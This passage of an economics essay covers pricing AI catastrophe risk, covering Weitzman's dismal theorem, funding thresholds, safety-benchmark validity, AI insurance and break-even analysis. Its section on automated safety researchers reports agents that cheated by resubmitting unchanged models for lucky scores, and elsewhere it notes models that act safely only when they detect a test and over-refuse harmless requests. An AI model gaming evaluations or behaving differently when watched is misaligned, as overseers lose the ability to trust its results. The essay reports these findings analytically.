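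People can't pay more than they have, so they wouldn't pay an unlimited amount for a real project even if the price of one more unit were unlimited. If society could guarantee 1 percent of today's consumption in every possible future, one more dollar would never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth now, and the price would be finite. Weitzman's result is an extreme case of a marginal price that is little use for estimating the value of a large change.

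### Replies to the dismal theorem

One reply is that utility is bounded, so the expected loss is finite, and so is the amount people would pay to remove the danger. But the marginal price may still be infinite. If η is 0.5, for example, utility never falls below zero, but the value of one more dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Another reply is to cap the loss directly. Weitzman himself does this by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. This minimum depends on λ, a value of statistical life for a whole civilisation, measured as a multiple of yearly consumption per person. With η at 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ).

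If λ is 100, roughly what studies of individual risk suggest, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1 percent. Ignoring discounting, a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending up at the floor would alone make a guaranteed unit of future consumption worth about 10 units today if λ is 100, and about 1,000 units if λ is 1,000. The price is now finite, but a tenfold disagreement about the value of civilisation produces a hundredfold disagreement about the price.

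The $34 trillion price of risk is capped because its calculation uses a finite value for each life, so the dismal theorem doesn't make it infinite. The problem returns if the analyst believes that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths but can't say by how much.

Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on risk aversion and the structure of uncertainty. For example, with η at 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The price is then finite if each halving is one-eighth as likely as the one before, but infinite if each is one-third as likely. Data from ordinary years would do little to distinguish these cases.

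Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The basic idea does not depend on the infinity. When a loss could be enormous and there is little experience from which to judge its likelihood, the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on the point beyond which the analyst stops counting larger losses.

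### When experts disagree about the probability

Weitzman's climate example uses 22 studies of how much warming would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He weights them equally and infers a roughly 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. An analyst could combine forecasts of AI risk in the same way, but the choice of method can change the shadow price a great deal.

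Suppose one expert puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, and a project would remove 1 percent of whatever risk exists. At $34 trillion per percentage point of risk removed, the project is worth $34 billion if the first expert is right and $3.4 trillion if the second is. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives an expected value of about $1.7 trillion, nearly all of it from the second expert's forecast. Some forecasters prefer to combine probabilities with a geometric mean, which gives a risk of 1 percent and a value of $340 billion.

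If the size of the loss is fixed, disagreement of this kind leaves the price finite, because the analyst can combine the two forecasts into a single probability and calculate as usual. Disagreement about how bad the worst outcome could be is a bigger problem, because combining forecasts with different spreads makes extreme losses more likely than they would be under a single forecast with a typical spread. Weitzman thinks ordinary expected utility already captures this effect, so the analyst doesn't need to add a separate dislike of unknown probabilities.

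If nobody can justify a set of weights, the analyst has a range of prices rather than a single price, but the range is still enough for some decisions. In the example, both experts would accept the project at $10 billion and reject it at $5 trillion. At $500 billion, the decision would depend on which expert the analyst believed.

### Spending that achieves nothing until it is enough

Suppose a safety programme achieves nothing until it has spent $10 billion, and then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. After $3 billion, the marginal value of spending is zero. A planner who looked only at marginal values would stop there, or never start, even if the whole programme were worth many times its cost.

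The value of a grant to this programme depends on how much other funders spend. A $50 million grant is responsible for the full 0.1-point cut if total spending would otherwise stop at $9.95 billion. It is worth nothing if spending would otherwise stop at $3 billion, or if others would have passed $10 billion anyway. The deception detector in the earlier example had a similar threshold, because it prevented a disaster only if all three developers used it.

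A marginal price can be useful again when the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $20 billion, each $1 billion adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. The expected cut in risk is then 0.005 percentage points per $1 billion, which covers the cost if the price of risk is above $200 billion per percentage point. For a donor who could otherwise fund malaria prevention, that price is $420 billion, so a $50 million grant is worth $105 million.

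These figures apply before anyone knows whether the early spending has worked. The next table shows the chance that another $1 billion succeeds if the early spending is known to have failed.

| Belief about the threshold | After $3 billion | After $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10 billion | 0% | 100% |
| Anywhere from zero to $20 billion | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| Anywhere from $8 billion to $12 billion | 0% | 33% |

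If the threshold could be anywhere up to $20 billion, each failure makes the next $1 billion more likely to succeed, because fewer possibilities remain. This is a poor reason to continue if failure also suggests that the programme could never work. Uncertainty about the threshold gives extra spending a marginal value only if the threshold might be close to the current level of spending. If the funder is confident that the threshold is at least $8 billion, for example, the first $8 billion still has no marginal value.

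### Why correct prices can support the wrong allocation

External effects can create a similar problem even when spending has no threshold. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, showed that harm to other firms can prevent a market from reaching the best allocation. Murty (2006) explains in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* that this happens because a firm can always shut down. Pollution can reduce the firm's output to zero but no further, so extra pollution eventually stops harming it.

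Suppose a company can build up to ten server halls next to a recording studio. Each hall would earn the company $1.5 million a year. The studio earns $10 million a year, but noise from each hall would reduce that by $2 million, so the studio would close once there were five.

| Halls | Company earns | Studio earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million |
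| 10 | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |

With no halls, building one would do $2 million of harm, so a corrective charge of $2 million per hall looks right, and the company builds nothing. With ten halls, the studio has already closed and adding or removing one hall doesn't affect it, so a charge of zero looks right, and the company keeps all ten. The charge equals the marginal harm in both situations, but only the second produces the highest total. The government can't learn this from the charges, so it has to compare the totals.

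Murty reports a general version of this result by William Baumol and David Bradford. Corrective taxes can support any efficient allocation, but if the external harm is strong enough, they may also support an inefficient one.

Selling the right to make noise would not solve the problem if the studio could sell an unlimited number of rights, because no price would balance supply and demand. At any positive price, the studio would close and offer an unlimited number, and at a price of zero or below, it would offer too few.

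Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution to the problem of externalities*, reply that this failure comes from how Starrett set up the market, not from external effects as such. Land, air and water can absorb only so much pollution, which limits the number of rights anyone could sell. In the example, a limit of ten halls is enough to solve the problem, because at any price between $1 million and $1.5 million per hall, the studio gains by selling all ten rights and the company gains by buying them. Murty accepts the argument for fixed resources such as land, but shows that the problem remains for harmful by-products that firms can keep producing, such as greenhouse gases. Automated spam seems closer to greenhouse gases than to land.

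Starrett's problem arises from harm to others, and the safety programme's threshold arises from how research produces results. In both cases, a marginal price correctly values a small step but does not show that a much larger step would lead to a better outcome. This is why spending nothing on the safety programme passes the marginal test, as does building no server halls.

### Testing whether a project is small enough

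Analysts can test whether a marginal price is good enough by valuing the project twice, once at the prices that hold without it and once at the prices that hold with it. If returns diminish smoothly, the project's true value lies between the two estimates, so a marginal price is good enough when both lead to the same decision. The test doesn't work for programmes with a threshold, because the marginal value can be zero both before and after the spending.

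A single grant will usually be small enough to value at a marginal price. A $20 million grant, for example, is about a millionth of yearly American consumption. If it removes 0.01 percent of the cumulative hazard when the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the value of further safety knowledge in Gan's model changes by less than 0.01 percent, so the same price can be used for the next grant.

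A national programme that halved the hazard from the same starting point would lower the value of further safety knowledge by 42 percent. If it also cost 15.8 percent of consumption, the share of income in Jones's published baseline, a marginal calculation with η at 2 would understate the welfare lost by paying for it by about 16 percent. A cheaper programme would avoid this error, but it could still change the risk enough to need a full comparison.

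A long halt to AI development would alter economic growth, the demand for chips and the behaviour of rival countries, so the analyst has to forecast the world with and without it and compare total welfare. A marginal price might work for a smaller change, such as delaying one model by a day. A foundation making hundreds of grants should also evaluate them as a group, since together they could change the risk as much as a national programme would.

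## Measuring how much risk a safety project removes

A foundation can reduce the risk of catastrophe only indirectly, by funding research. The research may produce a method that works, developers may adopt it, and it may then prevent a disaster. To estimate how much risk the money removes, an analyst has to quantify each of these steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

Suppose a $10 million project tries to train AI models not to deceive people. The analyst gives it a 20 percent chance of producing a usable method. The method would prevent 10 percent of the harm from deception wherever developers use it, developers responsible for half of the hazard would adopt it, and deception causes 30 percent of all hazard. On average, the project removes

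0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percent of cumulative hazard. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, it falls by about 0.065 percentage points.

If all four guesses are twice the true values, the real fall is only 0.004 points. If all four are half the true values, it is about 1 point. None of the guesses looks extreme, yet together they imply that each dollar removes more than 25,000 times as much risk as Shulman and Thornley assume for their $400 billion package. (The comparison is loose, because most of that package goes on preventing pandemics.)

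| Link | What people have measured | What they still guess |
|---|---|---|
| Money to research | Costs and numbers of participants | What the researchers would have done otherwise |
| Research to methods | Test scores before and after training | Whether the gains last in real use |
| Methods to adoption | Which companies publish safety plans | Which methods they use, and how carefully |
| Adoption to lower risk | That some smaller harms occur | Almost everything about catastrophes |

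### Research years per dollar

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published models of the first link. The models compared programmes that draw people into safety research, such as courses, prizes and conference events. Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

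For each participant, the models add up QARYs over a 60-year career:

∫₀⁶⁰ labour × role × ability × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI dt

The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it. Dividing that benefit by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness. The Center chose the weights itself. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. A research year that starts next year counts 20 percent less than one that starts today.

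In a simple case, a $100,000 programme supports 100 researchers whose work would otherwise have no relevance to safety, and raises that relevance to 0.01 for the rest of their careers. Over 60 years, each participant adds 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. At a 20 percent annual discount rate, the 60 years count as about 4.5, and the result falls to about 45 QARYs per $1 million.

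| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize contest on detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
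| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The Center also considered paying an outstanding scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year. With the published weights, that yields about 200 QARYs per $1 million, so a $5,200 party appears to be roughly 145 times as cost-effective. The party costs only about $15 per guest and attracts many professors, but its score also depends on how much it changes what the guests work on.

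People who knew the programmes gave their impressions of what participants worked on before and after, but nobody measured the change. For the prize contest, the assumed effect is equivalent to raising the share of researchers who study trojans from 50 to 51 percent. A survey comparing contestants with similar researchers who didn't enter would need about 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small.

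The discount rate can also change the ranking. At 20 percent, one research year today is worth six that start in eight years, which favours professionals over students. Someone who expects research to become 20 percent more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value a research year today at less than a quarter of one in eight years.

A QARY measures research input, so a year that leads nowhere counts as much as a year that produces a breakthrough if the topic and the researcher are the same. The relevance weight partly makes up for this, because rating trojans at ten is a judgement about how much the research will help. Such judgements may be good enough for choosing between a workshop and a summer course. To compare either with a data centre, an analyst also needs to know how much hazard one QARY removes, which the models don't estimate.

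### What the research produces

Later work has measured the results of safety research more directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Two of its three authors work at Anthropic, whose models ran the experiments.

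For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

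The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the geometric mean is 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 50. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing well on an easy benchmark and neglecting the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

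The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But in comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Those 6.4 hours cost roughly $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $1,200 for a researcher's eight hours at $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training.

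The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. If random error moved scores by about 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

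In another test, an agent prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of all ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The agent had optimised for the same audit, so the 65 percent score is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test would be.

This is good evidence that research on some safety problems has become cheap, but much weaker evidence that the resulting methods lower the risk of catastrophe. All ten failures were known in advance and had tests, while the most dangerous failure of a future model may be one that nobody has anticipated or built a test for. The researchers didn't check whether the gains last after further training on other tasks. A method that makes deception 25 percent less common could also prevent less than 25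 percent of the harm, if the remaining cases are the most harmful ones.

The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. Monitors caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more strongly could tamper with the evaluation.

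### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a poor measure of a safety project if its scores rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) raised this concern and, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026), found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general capability.

Suppose a developer trains a stronger model, applies a new safety method, and sees scores rise from 60 to 72. If the stronger model would have scored 69 without the method, the method added 3 points. Crediting it with all 12 would overstate its effect fourfold.

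Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, some pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another.

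One example is BBQ, a widely used bias test. One of its questions describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ are closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

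The format of a test can affect its results more than its subject does. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tend to give similar results even when they are meant to measure different things. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise one safety score while lowering another just by making its model more cautious.

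Desai and colleagues note that a concept like bias may have several separate parts, so even good tests of it may agree only weakly. In that case, an analyst can't treat a gain on one bias test as a gain in fairness generally.

Tests of AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at avoiding harmful tasks but the worst at recognising when a record of an agent's actions was harmless.

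Even the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. In one of the benchmarks, called R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Scores that averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. For accuracy on safe records alone, the correlation was 0.16. The benchmark's official score, known as F1, had a worse flaw. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

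F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With 52.7 percent unsafe records, that is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between avoiding harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks in a separate test. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the correlation suggests that they measure something real, though narrower than safety as a whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than general progress would predict.

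The experiment on automated researchers compares the same model before and after training, which avoids much of the problem because a larger model can't account for the gain. Chen and colleagues also found that methods developed against a single benchmark didn't work more generally, which is a good reason to use several benchmarks.

Even a perfect test of behaviour would leave out part of the risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a newer model may deserve a worse safety rating than an older one because it can help design weapons and the older one couldn't. If a new model gives dangerous help half as often but each instance does three times as much harm, expected harm rises by 50 percent.

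### Adoption and real accidents

Evidence on adoption consists mostly of documents. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most risk management remains voluntary. A published plan doesn't show whether a company uses a particular method or would drop it when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

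Companies have more reason to adopt safety methods that also improve their products. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition already pushes companies to reduce their models' false statements, because unreliable models sell badly to banks and other cautious customers. Protection against rare catastrophes brings no such advantage, and Trout cites press reports of leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release. The adoption rate of a popular reliability technique is therefore a poor estimate for a method that only helps in a disaster.

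The last link is easiest to study for small, frequent accidents. If a method cuts a company's reported accidents from 40 a month to 20, two months of records are fairly strong evidence that something changed. Even here, the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have documented scams and other criminal uses of AI but have little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

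Catastrophes leave no such record, so analysts have to reason from smaller accidents or tests. Smaller accidents are a reliable guide only if they share causes with catastrophes. Tests have become less reliable because models now more often tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the test after training yet be no safer in real use.

### Asking experts

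When there are no data on an outcome, analysts often ask specialists to estimate its probability. Estimates for AI catastrophe vary widely. Trout cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates ranging from almost zero to near certainty. Some of this variation comes from different definitions and time limits.

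Discussion has done little to narrow disagreement about the risk from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity for months with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The median specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

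These medians describe the level of risk. A shadow price also depends on how far the risk would fall if safety research received more money, and people have asked about that much less often. Rob Bensinger came close in an informal 2021 survey, when he asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median of 44 answers was about 20 percent. That suggests the respondents thought research could achieve a lot in total, but a funder can't infer from it how much the next $100 million would reduce the risk. The respondents also worked in the field that would receive the money.

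In a larger survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on frequent, less serious harms such as biased decisions, that share hardly changed, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The answers are evidence that spending should rise, but they don't measure how much risk the extra spending would remove.

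It is hard to ask experts how much safety spending reduces risk. An expert who answers in whole percentages can't express a fall from 12 to 11.98 percent. Comparing forecasts for high and low funding can also mislead. Governments are likely to spend more after a frightening accident, so an expert could reasonably expect more danger in a future with high funding even if every dollar helps. It is better to ask experts about a specific extra grant, with everything else held fixed, and have them estimate each step between the grant and lower risk separately. For example, they could estimate the chance that $10 million produces a usable method and the share of developers who would adopt it. Observers can later check some of these estimates, which they can't do for a forecast of extinction.

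### What an insurance premium reveals

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than someone answering a survey. Premiums might therefore show how much a safety method is worth. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examines how well this could work.

A premium covers expected claims plus the insurer's costs, its profit and a margin for uncertainty. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe coverage to be about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for ordinary cyber insurance.

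Suppose a developer pays $16 million a year for $200 million of cover, and the insurer expects to pay out half of its premiums. Expected claims are then $8 million a year, which is equivalent to a 4 percent annual chance of a full payout. If the premium fell to $14 million after the developer adopted a safety method, the insurer would apparently expect the method to prevent $1 million of claims a year.

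In practice, the premium might not change. Trout expects insurers to price AI risk crudely, using facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. They may find it too hard to judge whether one developer's training methods are better than another's. They can still refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as some cyber insurers do with companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. Such a rule shows that the insurer thinks the safeguard is useful, but it doesn't show how useful the insurer thinks it is.

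For the largest losses, there may be no premium to observe. AI insurance currently covers small and medium product accidents. Insurers usually exclude attacks with biological or nuclear weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, and nobody could make a claim after human extinction. Trout also expects supply to break down if a developer needs much more than $500 million of cover. An insurer with a $500 million limit pays the same for a $500 million accident as for a $5 trillion one, so the premium doesn't reflect how far losses could exceed the limit.

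Liability insurance also covers only what courts would order the developer to pay. Trout notes that the law deals poorly with harm that is spread thinly over many people, appears long afterwards or has no clear chain of causes. A market price would be most useful for these diffuse losses.

Insurers could fund safety research to reduce their own claims, but spillovers discourage them. Suppose five insurers each cover a fifth of the industry, and a $10 million research project would cut total claims by $30 million. Each insurer would save only $6 million, so none would pay for it alone. Competitors could use the results to offer the same customers lower premiums, and customers might cancel their policies once they felt safe.

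Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover and encouraging them to form one jointly owned insurer, as American nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island accident. In the example, a single insurer would save the full $30 million and fund the project. It would still ignore losses above its limit, and Trout doubts that it would pay for entirely new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products. Such research would still need public grants.

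### Three corrections

An analyst who estimates each link well will still get the wrong answer if they compare the project with a world in which nothing else happens. The next table applies three corrections to the $10 million project against deception, using the earlier assumption of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

| | Hazard removed | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.300% | 0.065 points |
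| Others would find the method 15 months later | 0.075% | 0.016 points |
| The project speeds up capability by one hour | 0.062% | 0.013 points |
| Users' extra risk-taking cancels 30% of the protection | 0.040% | 0.009 points |

If another team would have found the same method later, a safety project deserves credit only for the risk it removes before then. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, about a quarter of the hazard falls in the first 15 months. A project that delivers a method at the start, when another team would have delivered it in month 15, is therefore worth about a quarter as much as one whose method nobody else would have found. If the other team would have been only a few weeks behind, the project is worth almost nothing.

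The experiment with automated researchers suggests that this correction will often be large. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier research. When five agents costing $4 an hour keep finding similar solutions, funding a human team to find another probably changes little. Designing the first test for a failure may be harder to replace, because the agents need such a test before they can start.

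Safety work can also make models more capable, which can make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Chen and colleagues checked that their methods didn't make models worse at general tasks, but a method that made a model better would have passed the same check.

Gan's comparison of compute sources gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Taking one more percentage point of compute out of capability research causes a three-day delay, which removes about 0.008 of hazard, or 0.9 percent of the total. If acceleration has an equal and opposite effect, each day of acceleration adds about 0.3 percent, as much as the project against deception removes before any correction. If Gan's assumptions about the danger of speed are right, a safety method that saved a laboratory even a few days of capability research could do more harm than good.

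**Users may take more risk.** In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, cancelling its benefit. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect, but the mechanism also applies to AI. If a method makes each use of a model 40 percent less likely to cause harm and people use the model 50 percent more, total harm falls by only 10 percent. If use rises by more than 67 percent, total harm increases.

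The 30 percent in the table is a guess. It is close to the share of a safety gain that Gan's racing laboratories cancel by moving faster, but users may behave differently. Trout suggests that accidents caused by false statements have stayed small partly because banks don't trust unreliable models with their most important operations. A more reliable model would make fewer mistakes, but banks might then use it where a single mistake costs far more. To estimate the effect, an analyst would need records of how customers changed their use of a model after it became safer, including which tasks they stopped checking by hand.

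## Ranking projects when the price of risk is uncertain

An analyst who can't estimate how much risk a project removes can still work out how much it would have to remove. Break-even analysis finds how large an unknown benefit must be for a project to cover its cost. If a project costs C, brings other net benefits of B, and p is the price of one percentage point of risk, it breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by

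R* = (C − B) / p

percentage points. Take a $1 billion project with no other benefits. At $34 trillion a point, the price built up from what Americans would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, the project has to lower the probability by about 0.00003 points, or 3 in ten million. At a hundredth of that price, $340 billion a point, it has to lower it by about 0.003 points, or 3 in 100,000. The lower price is close to the $420 billion that suits a donor who could otherwise prevent deaths from malaria.

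### Break-even analysis in official guidance

American agencies already use this method. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, an agency that can't put a money value on an important benefit should consider a "threshold" analysis, which calculates how small that benefit could be before the rule's net benefits fall to zero. Agencies have used the method for rules against terrorism, where they can estimate what screening costs but not how many attacks it prevents. If an attack would cost $2 billion, a rule that costs $100 million a year breaks even by preventing one attack every 20 years.

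Under the circular, if a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency should also attach probabilities to the main uncertainties. A break-even figure alone would therefore not be enough for an AI regulation that large.

British officials follow the Treasury's Green Book, which uses "switching values", the values an input would need to take for the recommended option to change. A switching value can differ from the break-even value because the rejected option may also have a net benefit. Suppose the alternative to the $1 billion safety project costs the same and has a net benefit of $500 million. At $340 billion a point, the safety project breaks even if it cuts risk by 0.0029 points, but officials should prefer it only if it cuts risk by more than 0.0044 points.

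Someone still has to judge whether the required cut in risk is plausible. One way is to express it as a share of the total risk, as in the next table for the $1 billion project.

| Total probability of an AI catastrophe | Share to remove at $34 trillion a point | Share to remove at $340 billion a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 29% |
| 0.38% (the median superforecaster) | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

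The top right-hand cell is the most useful. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01 percent and uses the lower price can reject the project with some confidence, because it would have to remove 29 percent of that risk, which one programme is unlikely to do.

The other cells are much less conclusive. Nearly any project labeled "safety" would appear to meet a requirement of 0.0003 percent, including useless ones, because nobody could distinguish an effect that small from zero or from a slight increase in risk. By the same arithmetic, a capability project with a net benefit of $1 billion stops being worthwhile if it raises the probability of catastrophe by 3 in ten million, and its sponsor couldn't rule out an increase that small.

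### What a national programme would have to achieve

The American research organisation RAND has applied this reasoning to AI. Its October 2025 report examined what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. A second study followed in March 2026. According to *Realitätsprüfung einer großen nationalen F&E-Investition in KI-Vertrauenswürdigkeit, Sicherheit und Schutz* (2026), a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks, the study used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

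The case for such a programme need not rest on catastrophe alone. Brian Jackson, who co-authored RAND's 2025 work on preparing for AI disasters, expects damaging accidents to become normal in an economy that relies on AI agents. His *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) cites the earlier work's description of accidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. All of them would fall well below a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of AI's benefit or even make its net benefit negative.

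Suppose a ten-year programme costs $10 billion. Without discounting, it has to prevent $1 billion of losses a year to pay for itself.

| Yearly cost of ordinary AI accidents | Share the programme must prevent |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | 1% |

If accidents cost $10 billion a year and the programme prevents only 4 percent of them, it recovers $4 billion of its cost. To recover the other $6 billion, it must lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.00018 points if each point is worth $34 trillion, or by 0.018 points if each is worth $340 billion. The price of risk matters only for the part of the cost that preventing ordinary accidents doesn't cover. If accidents turn out to be costly and preventable, an official could approve the programme without having any view about extinction.

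There is no reliable total for what AI accidents cost now, and the severe ones haven't happened yet. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would help estimate the size of the losses, but not the share a research programme could prevent, which is the right-hand column of the table.

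Jackson also argues that managing risk well can be a competitive advantage. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Each gains $100 billion a year from it, but accidents cost the early country 40 percent of its gain and the late one 20 percent. The late country keeps $80 billion a year against $60 billion, so it catches up in total net gains eight years after the early country started. If Jackson is right, part of the return on safety goes to whoever pays for it, and the private ranking undervalues safety by less than the earlier examples suggest. This applies only to accidents that hit the adopter, because a catastrophe that hit everyone would give no one an advantage.

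### Four projects at $1 billion each

A break-even figure tests one project at a time. To see how an uncertain price affects a ranking, suppose a government can fund any of four projects, each costing $1 billion:

- **Data centre:** more capacity for running existing models.
- **Capability research:** better training methods, some of which leak to other laboratories.
- **Open safety research:** methods that the researchers publish for anyone to use.
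- **Dual-use safety research:** a technique that makes AI agents more reliable, and so also speeds up capability research.

All the numbers are invented. The first table leaves catastrophe out and is in millions of dollars.

| | Data centre | Capability research | Open safety | Dual-use safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private net | +250 | +400 | −900 | −100 |
| Gains to others | +200 | +1,400 | +600 | +900 |
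| Ordinary losses to others | −150 | −600 | 0 | −200 |
| **Social net before catastrophe** | **+300** | **+1,200** | **−300** | **+600** |

Capability research has the highest private return, followed by the data centre, dual-use safety research and open safety research. Dual-use safety moves above the data centre when effects on other people are counted, because its spillovers are larger. Open safety stays last, because the $600 million outsiders gain from the ordinary accidents it prevents doesn't make up for its owner's loss.

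Suppose open safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The dual-use technique directly lowers it by the same amount, but also makes dangerous models arrive sooner, which adds back 0.006 points.

| | Data centre | Capability research | Open safety | Dual-use safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability (points) | +0.001 | +0.005 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Social net at $34 trillion a point | −$34 billion | −$169 billion | +$340 billion | +$137 billion |
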